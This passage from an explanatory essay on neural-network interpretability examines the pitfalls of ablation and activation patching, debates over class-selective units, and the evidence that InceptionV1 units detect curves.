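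*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the opposite for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Later components may depend on the constant part of that output, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps.

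Ahmad and colleagues put all these choices on one scale. Take a unit's value for a statement and its value for the partner statement. Let *m* be the midpoint between the two values and Δ the partner's value minus the statement's own. Setting the unit to *v* then gives a dose of

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 replaces the unit's value with its value on the other statement.

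Suppose a unit's value is 11 for true statements and 9 for false ones. Mean ablation sets it to 10, which is a dose of 0. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −10 for a true statement and +10 for a false one. This makes every statement look false, ten times as strongly as a real false statement would, instead of removing the signal.

### How much of the effect concerns curves

Suppose a later layer adds the mixed unit's activation to a score, with a weight of 1 for every input. Zero ablation removes the following amounts from the score.

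| Patch contains | Patches | Removed from each | Total removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred curve | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 15% |
| Text | 200 | 0.7 | 140 | 27% |
| Fur | 500 | 0.6 | 300 | 58% |

An experimenter who runs the ablation only on curves will see the score fall by 0.8 every time. This shows that the network uses the unit when it processes curves, but the test misses 85% of the unit's contribution. An ablation can show that a unit is specific to curves only if the experimenter measures its effects on a broad set of inputs.

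Even on a broad stimulus set, ablation measures how specifically the network uses a unit, which can differ from how specifically the unit responds. In the earlier example, a later layer could subtract a second unit, driven only by text and fur, from the mixed unit. If that layer applies a ReLU to the difference, its output is 0.8 for the preferred curve and zero for text or fur. Ablating the mixed unit then lowers the output for curves to zero and changes nothing for text or fur, even though the mixed unit responds to all three.

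Ablating the second unit instead would raise the output for text from zero to 0.7, as if a curve had appeared. Someone who knew only that this unit responds to text and fur would not have guessed that the network needs it to detect curves.

### When ablation changes nothing

If ablating a unit has no effect, the network may still use it. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 when a bed is visible, and a later unit outputs the smaller of 1 and their sum. Ablating either unit alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. An experimenter who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

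Accuracy can hide an effect in a similar way. If a photograph scores 9 for "bedroom" and 6 for the next category, removing a unit that adds 2 to the bedroom score leaves the label unchanged. Recording the scores as well as the labels reveals the drop.

How much a network depends on individual units also varies with training. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. As they removed more units, performance fell less in the five networks that generalised best than in the five that generalised worst.

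When a component of a language model is removed, later components often seem to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this *self-repair* in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

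Ahmad and colleagues argue that a later unit can appear to compensate for an ablated one without any backup mechanism switching on. Suppose a unit adds 5 to a score and a later unit always subtracts 40% of whatever the first unit adds, leaving a net contribution of 3. Removing the first unit then lowers the score by 3 instead of 5. The later unit appears to have made up the other 2, but it follows the same rule before and after the removal.

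They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, they varied the dose to one or two neurons that strongly affected the verdict and measured the contributions of later neurons and other directions. Of the 81 contributions measured across the four models, 68 rose or fell roughly in a straight line with the dose, and 52 of those 68 counteracted the first neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

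This is good evidence for standing opposition on one task with a one-word answer, but it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair to the rescaling of activations near the end of the model. In either case, ablating groups of units, or holding later units at their original values while ablating an earlier one, can reveal a contribution that a simple ablation underestimates.

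### The argument over class-selective units

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether the most selective units are the most important. They measured selectivity with the class-mean index that Gale and colleagues later criticised, set each unit or whole channel to zero, and recorded the rise in the network's error on test images.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their highly selective units might be misleading.

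Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured accuracy on each category separately. One channel in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall channel reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

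Choosing the worst of 365 categories exaggerates the damage somewhat. Suppose removing a channel changed whether the network was right on a random 5% of images, equally often in each direction. With the 200 test images per category that Zhou and colleagues had for places, the worst category would typically lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy. With the 50 per category they had for ImageNet, the worst of 1,000 would lose about 10. The bed and waterfall results are much too large to be explained this way. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, and these did less damage to their worst category than single channels did.

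They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that ablating selective channels tended to do less damage overall. But ablating a more selective channel tended to do more damage to the category it affected most. A simple classifier given a channel's selectivity for every category correctly predicted the most damaged category 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

Both results can be true because one concerns accuracy in individual categories and the other concerns overall accuracy. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. A channel that detects some common edge might be slightly useful for every category, and if removing it lowered accuracy by 1 point in each, overall accuracy would also fall by 1 point. Selective units can therefore seem unimportant on average even when the network depends on them for particular categories.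 *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important for most classes, some for only a few and some for none.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. They added a term to the training objective that either penalised or rewarded the average class selectivity of the units. Reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 in a ResNet18 trained on a smaller version of ImageNet raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing it about twentyfold lowered accuracy by roughly 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity also lowered accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting in the ResNet18.

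The networks might still have been selective, with the selectivity spread over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combination in each layer, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in these combinations too, though less so in the last two convolutional layers.

These experiments show that an image classifier can work without much class selectivity, but not that an ordinary classifier makes no use of its selective units. Leavitt and Morcos changed how the networks learned, while Zhou and colleagues damaged networks that had already learned to rely on particular units.

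All three studies measured selectivity for whole categories, so they also don't settle whether units with clean orientation curves matter. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita that found the opposite pattern for orientation, where ablating highly selective units caused more damage than ablating less selective ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablating several units at once has suggested a mild benefit from class selectivity that ablating them one at a time did not reveal.

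More recent evidence shows that single units can matter a great deal for a narrow task. In Llama-3-8B, Ahmad and colleagues gave one neuron the value it takes on a paired statement with the opposite truth value, and the model's separation between true and false statements fell by 53%. They describe this as the neuron's share of the effect, but the swap reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it. If the response is linear, the neuron's own contribution is about half that, or 26%, which is still large for one neuron among hundreds of thousands.

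### Interventions that work by the wrong route

An intervention can also have a large effect through a mechanism the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how this can happen when researchers patch a direction in a layer instead of a single unit.

A network can copy its input *x* using three hidden units with values *x*, 0 and *x*, where the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit does not affect the output because its outgoing weight is zero. Changing the second unit would change the output, but its value is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

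We can now patch along the direction that weights the first two units equally, using values from an input of 5 while the network processes an input of 1. The patch has to raise the sum of these two units from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each, changing the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network would give for an input of 5. The patch worked by activating the second unit, which is zero for every real input, yet the matching output makes it look as if the patch found where the network stores its input.

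Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The right answer is Mary. They optimised a direction in the units of one layer so that patching it from a sentence with the names in the other order would make the model choose John.

Patching this direction reduced the gap between the scores for the two names by 47%, but patching the entire layer containing it widened the gap by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's outgoing weights ignore shrank the reduction from 47% to 13.5%. A direction found in the model's residual stream passed the same test, with its reduction falling only from 141% to 128%. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, preferred the other name.

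Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They see these results as ordinary facts about how networks represent information, because natural activations often vary along directions that later weights filter out. They also point out that patching the direction in the GPT-2 layer changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, while patching the direction in the residual stream changed 75%. They interpret the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything.

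Wu and colleagues also try to show that Makelov and colleagues' test rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the third unit is plainly the right answer. After they remove the part of its direction that has no effect through the outgoing weights, patching raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on leaving the shortened direction unscaled. Patching normally uses directions of length 1, and rescaling this one to length 1 gives an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions here. The example is therefore a weak argument against the test, but it does show that a misleading direction can pass.

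The two groups agree on what happens inside the network and differ mainly over what to conclude from it. A patch that works through a silent unit is still effective if the aim is to control the output, but it gives a false positive if the claim is that the network normally uses the patched direction to represent its input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue similarly that whether an unnatural activation does harm depends on the claim.

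Even if a unit is set to a value it often takes, its combination with other units' values may be unnatural. The mixed unit's most common activation is zero, but on a patch of text, where the second unit is at 0.7, no natural input would leave the mixed unit at zero. Grant and colleagues prove that patching enough single units between inputs will produce an unnatural combination, unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the unit axes.

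In another of their examples, adding the average difference between classes A and B to an input from class B makes a small ReLU network answer A. For one of the two B inputs, this patch works only by activating a hidden unit that stays at zero for every natural input. In some contexts, the same patch makes the network choose a third class that no natural input would produce there.

One suggested safeguard is to move the patched activation back to the nearest point between natural activations from class A. This cancels the effect in the example, but the new point lies halfway between two natural examples of A, and the network doesn't classify it as A either. An average of natural activations can therefore be unnatural itself. A more direct test, which Grant and colleagues also recommend, is to check whether an intervention activates units that were inactive for all natural inputs.

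### Averages and rival explanations

An intervention that stays close to natural activations can still mislead if the researcher reports only its average effect. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes a sparse autoencoder latent that seemed important for the task with Mary and John, but its activations showed that it took part only when the repeated name came first.

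If such a latent changes the score by 2 on half the sentences and by nothing on the rest, the average is 1, even though no sentence's score changes by 1. A dataset with only one kind of sentence would give an average of 2 or 0, depending on the kind. The same note reports that adding a fixed vector to a model's activations shifted its answers smoothly in the intended direction on average, but moved a significant fraction of them the opposite way.

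Plotting the effect on every input would expose both problems. If researchers then notice a subgroup with a different effect, they should confirm it on new inputs, as they should with units chosen by a search.

Even a causal result that holds on every input may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every subset of its units and connections that could carry the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

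They also tested two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs aren't both true. The other checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. For each algorithm, they looked for units whose activations could stand for its intermediate steps, so that changing those activations had the same effect as changing the steps. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total, in different parts of the network.

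These explanations conflict about individual units. For example, a unit might detect "at least one input is true" under one explanation and "only the first is true" under another. Nobody knows how often this happens in large networks, because nobody can test every possible explanation of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each helps them predict or control the network. Those who want a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require it to pass several different kinds of test.

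## A full examination of one claim: curve detectors in InceptionV1

Few explanations have been tested in as many ways as the claim that ten units in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 detect curves. Gorton considers these units probably the best characterised in the network. A team at OpenAI expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) outlined seven arguments that the units detect curves, and the team published most of the experiments later that year.

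They chose curves partly because researchers disagreed about what units detect. Most accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted claims about detectors for ears, cars or faces. A curve is only slightly more complicated than an edge and is easy to draw. Each of the ten units responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, within its own range of orientations. The hand labelling covered only one of them, 3b:379 (channel 379 of mixed3b).

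### What the team claimed

The team divided "these units detect curves" into four claims, which overlap with the five from the opening section.

| Claim | Meaning | Nearest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves drive the unit, rather than something that tends to appear with them | Preference and part of specificity |
| Generality | The unit responds to curves of many radii, colours, brightnesses and textures | Sensitivity and invariance |
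| Purity | The unit has no meaningful second function | Specificity |
| Family | Together, the units cover every orientation | None |

"Causality" here means the image's effect on the unit. The claim of use is about the unit's effect on the rest of the network. It isn't one of the four claims, although *Zoom In* argues for it separately. The family claim is about all ten units, so even perfect evidence about 3b:379 couldn't settle it.

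### Optimised images and photographs

The team first used an optimiser to find images that activate the units as strongly as possible, and the result was always a curve. They then optimised several images at once with a diversity term, which favours images that differ from each other, and every image was still a curve.

This is good evidence against a second feature that drives the unit about as strongly as curves do. Optimised images had already revealed such features in another InceptionV1 unit, 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. But optimisation could easily miss a weaker feature, because it favours only images that produce very strong responses. The team recognised this and used photographs next.

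The pre-activation of 3b:379 averages about −200 on ImageNet and is above zero in only 11% of cases. The team sampled image patches at random from each level of activation. The strongest responses came from curves like those in the optimised images, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Patches with activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arc. Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation suppressed the unit, producing the most negative values.

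Many of the patches that activated unit 3b:379 most were clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer, mixed3a, by its weight to 3b:379. They then used an optimiser to generate images that excite the same mixture of mixed3a units. The images showed curves, which suggests that clocks activate the unit because of their curved rims.

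These contributions are approximate because multiplying the two sets of weights together ignores the ReLU in the narrow intermediate step between mixed3a and the curve detectors, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge in *Zoom In*.

### Sorting 800 patches by hand

One researcher then labelled more than 800 patches without seeing their activations. He drew a fixed number from each band of activation, 100 activation units wide, and sorted them into four groups:

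- curves, with an orientation close to that in the optimised images;
- imperfect curves, with a significant defect such as being too flat;
- opposing curves, more than 45 degrees off;
- unrelated images, with no curve.

The groups separated clearly by activation, and the patches with strong activations were nearly all curves. But strong activations are rare. After weighting each activation band by how often it occurs in ImageNet, the team found that most patches labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all.

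The team also weighted each patch by its activation to estimate how much of the unit's total output came from each group. Curves and imperfect curves together supplied 55%. In the invented unit that responds to curves, text and fur, the preferred curve supplied only 15%, although that figure didn't include imperfect curves.

The team found that positive activations follow a roughly exponential distribution, which helps explain both results. If the distribution were exactly exponential, with an average positive activation of *m*, the patches would divide as follows.

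| Activation | Share of patches | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0% |
| Up to *m* | 7.0% | 26% |
| *m* to 2*m* | 2.6% | 33% |
| 2*m* to 4*m* | 1.3% | 31% |
| Above 4*m* | 0.2% | 9% |

The strongest responses, which look the most convincing, therefore make up only a small part of what the unit sends to later layers.

### Are the missed curves labelling errors?

The team attributes the missed curves at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of curves. Even rare errors could matter. If the researcher wrongly saw a curve in 1% of the patches with zero activation, those mistakes would make up 0.89% of all patches, more than four times the share of patches with activations above 4*m*. The team left out a precision-recall curve for this reason.

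Rarity can't lower recall by itself, but it increases the effect of a given rate of false labels on measured recall. To find out how much of the low recall comes from labeling errors, someone would have to measure the error rate, for example by having several people label the same patches from the zero band.

The researcher probably made errors in the other direction too, by missing curves that were there. After looking at hundreds of curves, the researcher started seeing afterimages and had trouble telling faint curves from illusions. When the team examined patches that activated the unit but weren't labelled as curves, drawings of the contributions from mixed3a often showed subtle curves. The team concluded that the unit was better than a person at detecting curves in these cases.

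This doesn't follow from the drawings alone. Suppose a patch of fur weakly activates several early curve detectors in mixed3a, which in turn activate 3b:379. The drawing represents those early detectors, so it will show a curve whether they responded to a faint curve in the fur or to something else. The drawing is good evidence of how the patch activated the unit, but not of what was in the patch.

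Checking only patches that activate the unit also biases the result, because apparent false positives can be reclassified as correct detections while any faint curves the unit missed stay hidden.

The 55% figure has a similar limitation. The team introduced it because they doubted that the many patches with zero activation matter much for understanding the unit. That is reasonable for describing the unit's output, but a missed curve adds nothing to that output, so the figure can't measure how many curves the unit misses.

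It also leaves 45% of the output to patches labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. The team thinks these are labelling errors or noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. Either is possible, but so is a weak second feature. The team concluded that any second function would have to be rare, whereas *Zoom In* more carefully says that other stimuli must either be rare or cause weaker activations. By the exponential estimate, 7% of all patches produce a positive response below the average, so a feature that activates the unit only weakly could be quite common.

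Fur is an obvious candidate for what activates the unit in "unrelated" patches. The curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, a pattern the team calls *combing*. The team suggests that later layers may use the curve detectors to help detect fur. It also suggests that combing could arise because curved objects often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel, or as a side effect of how the network builds the units. A simple first check would be to compare how often fur appears in "unrelated" patches that do and don't activate the unit.

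### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test the ten units together, the team took photographs that activated one of them and rotated each photograph in small steps. The unit's response fell off on both sides of its peak like a Gaussian, and as it faded, the next unit began to respond.

Part of the fall in activation could come from selection, because the team chose photographs that activated the unit at their original angle. But that can't explain why the other units responded in order as the photograph turned. Their ordered response is strong evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same feature, but weaker evidence that the feature is a curve, because everything else in the photograph rotates too.

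Drawn curves address that problem. The team varied both orientation and radius in the crossed design described earlier and plotted the responses as a heat map. The strongest response was 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on the dataset.

That number is large partly because the unit is usually at zero, which keeps its standard deviation small. If the standard deviation was calculated after the ReLU, it is 0.46*m* by the exponential estimate, so the strongest drawn curve produced about 11*m*. About one natural patch in 570,000 would activate the unit as strongly. Mixed3b has 784 positions per image, so that is roughly one patch for every 700 photographs. This assumes the distribution stays exponential that far out, which anyone could check by finding the highest activation in the dataset.

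The heat map also showed that the unit responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. This is because a tighter curve turns through more angles over the same length. A 60-pixel arc turns through 11 degrees at a radius of 300 pixels, 57 degrees at 60, and 172 degrees at 20. The width of a tuning curve measured at one radius therefore wouldn't apply at others.

In the most troubling result, barely visible changes in orientation or radius shifted the response by several standard deviations. By the same estimate, three standard deviations is 1.4*m*, more than the average positive response. The team took this to mean that the units are fragile, and saw the same problem in other kinds of unit as early as the network's second layer.

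"Fragile" is a fair description of the responses, but it doesn't explain them. Some of the effect might come from drawing thin curves on a pixel grid, since a small rotation changes which pixels the edge covers. Averaging the responses over several tiny shifts in position would show how much. Whatever the cause, the response to a single drawing doesn't reliably measure how well the unit responds to that kind of curve.

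Some ways of plotting the results hide this. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied the same kind of test to newer image networks. For each angle, it plotted the highest activation across all patches and curvatures. If a feature's responses to five curvatures at one angle were 10, 2, 11, 3 and 9, the plot would show 11. Such a plot can show the feature's preferred angle, but it gives little evidence of whether the feature responds reliably to curves at that angle.

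The team also changed the colours of the drawn curves and filled in the shapes, and reported that the units were largely invariant to these changes. *Zoom In* adds that the units prefer different colours on the two sides of the curve. The changes therefore leave the units' preferred orientation mostly the same, but colour can still affect how strongly they respond.

### Curves or just edges?

The curve detectors tolerate such a wide range of radii that they respond somewhat even to straight edges, which are curves with an infinite radius. They may therefore respond to any shape that contains an edge in their preferred orientation, much as AlexNet's Conv2-113 does.

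To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines and varied their orientation and how sharply they bent. The heat map showed two bands of activity, one for each line, where that line matched part of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met and the angle looked most like the curve.

They then rounded the angle into a curve in several stages. At each stage, the strongest response increased, and the space between the two bands filled in. A unit that responded only to the edges would not be expected to respond more strongly to the rounder shapes, and a corner detector would have responded more strongly to the sharper ones. This is the study's best test of causality because the alternative explanations predict different results.

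### A curve detector that prefers cups

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers, and the team compared them by plotting each unit's response around a circle. In the first two layers, conv2d2 and mixed3a, the units also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The team calls these weak responses *echoes*, and the ten units in mixed3b don't have them.

The plots for mixed3b show two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. No unit responds strongly to orientations in these gaps. The team notes that the double curve detectors help fill them. Gorton later found sparse autoencoder latents for some of the missing orientations.

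In the next layer, unit 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responded to curves at two other orientations. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles. A tilted circle looks like an ellipse, and the tight bends at the ellipse's two ends may account for the responses at the other orientations.

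The extra peaks in the unit's response to synthetic curves were a sign that "curve" might be the wrong label, but they didn't show which label was right. Without them, the plot would have looked as clean as the one for 3b:379. The team says that choosing between "curve" and "cup" is partly a matter of judgement in this layer, where the network moves from abstract shapes to objects. It would help to test the unit with tilted rings drawn on a plain background, and with arcs cut from photographs of things that aren't round.

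### Reading the weights

The tests so far show the network images and measure its responses. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) instead studied the weights to determine how the curve detectors work, then built a copy by hand.

A curve detector in mixed3b has a five-by-five grid of weights for each channel in mixed3a. If the mixed3a channel detects curves of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the curve, so the mixed3b unit responds to a small piece of the curve at each point. The weights along the curve are negative for a mixed3a curve detector facing the opposite way.

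An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that at each of five points along the arc, the weight is 0.4 from the matching early detector and −0.4 from the opposite one. Each early detector outputs 1 for its own curve and, because of its echo, 0.2 for the opposite curve. The preferred curve then contributes 5 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 1.6 to the pre-activation, and the opposite curve contributes −1.6. A straight line that activates both early detectors equally contributes zero.

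This would explain why 3b:379 has its most negative values for curves in the wrong orientation, and why the echoes disappear in mixed3b. Real weights are less tidy than this pattern. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with four curve detectors chosen for their clean weights and evenly spaced orientations.

Weights can provide evidence about specificity that no stimulus family can. If a text detector in mixed3a had a large positive weight to 3b:379, that weight would be visible even if nobody had thought to show the unit any text. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation, but they acknowledge in *Zoom In* that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

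Those smaller weights could add up. Mixed3a has 256 channels, so each curve detector has 256 × 25 = 6,400 combined weights. In the example above, a perfectly matching curve adds 2.0 through five large weights. A texture that fully activated 400 inputs with weights of 0.005 would add the same amount. Interpreting the weights also requires correct labels for the units in mixed3a, which may be polysemantic themselves.

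### Building the detectors by hand

Rohin Shah describes the hand-built version of the circuit in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the work. One of the researchers set its weights without looking at the original network. Edge filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these combine into the final curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but most of them are rotated copies of one another, so there are effectively only about 1,000 to understand.

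In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a hand-built curve-detection circuit with hundreds of units across five layers and weights filled in by a small Python program. The hand-built units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the natural ones do.

The copy shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to produce the tuning. This adds to the behavioural tests, because a researcher can describe a unit's behaviour accurately without knowing how to build the unit. Someone with a badly mistaken account of the circuit probably could not have made the copy work.

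However, it adds almost nothing to the case for purity, because that comparison used drawn curves. As with the pure and mixed units in the earlier example, the hand-built detector and 3b:379 could match on every drawn curve even if 3b:379 also responded to fur.

The copy also lacks the natural units' robustness to colours and textures, as Shah notes, so it doesn't explain how those units achieve that part of their generality.

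*200 COP in MI*, a later overview of open problems in interpretability, says that the researchers also inserted the hand-built units into InceptionV1 and mostly recovered its original performance. To judge this result, we need to know how much performance the network loses without any curve detectors. If removing them lowered accuracy from 69% to 63% and the hand-built units raised it to 68%, those units would recover five sixths of the loss. But if removing them lowered accuracy only to 68.8%, performance would stay mostly intact even if the hand-built units were useless.

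### The verdict on each claim

There is strong evidence that curves drive these units, because optimised images, rounded angles and the weights all support this conclusion and each method has different weaknesses. The most useful additional test would be to straighten a curved edge in photographs while keeping its colours and texture. If curves drive these units, this edit should reduce the pre-activation much more than an equally large distortion that leaves the curve intact.

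The evidence only partly establishes that the units detect curves in general. They keep their preferred orientation over many radii and colours, but small changes in a curve can alter the response a great deal, and nobody knows what share of natural curves activates them. Researchers could measure this directly by adding curves of known radius and contrast to ordinary photographs. Having people look for the same curves, without knowing which patches contain one, would also test whether the units detect curves that people miss.

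Purity is well supported for strong responses but unresolved for weak ones. Researchers could use the hand-built units to test for a second feature without guessing in advance what it is. They would run the natural and hand-built versions on the same random photographs and pick out the patches where the natural unit responds much more strongly. Some of these patches will contain coloured or textured curves that the hand-built unit misses, so a blind labeller would need to set those aside. If fur or anything else is common among the rest, it is probably a second feature.

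The family claim is too strong for the ten units alone, because they leave gaps between orientations. It may be true if the double curve detectors count as members. To test it, researchers could draw curves at every degree from 0 to 359, record the strongest response from any unit at each angle, and report the lowest of these values. A high minimum would show that the family covers every orientation, which a high average would not.

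Olah and colleagues report that the curve detectors feed later detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect, so the network probably uses them as information about curves. In his talk, Olah gave more direct evidence of use for a different unit. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The equivalent test here would be to ablate all ten curve detectors, then replace them with the hand-built ones. Researchers should report the accuracy of the intact, ablated and rebuilt networks, and the responses of the circle and spiral detectors in each.
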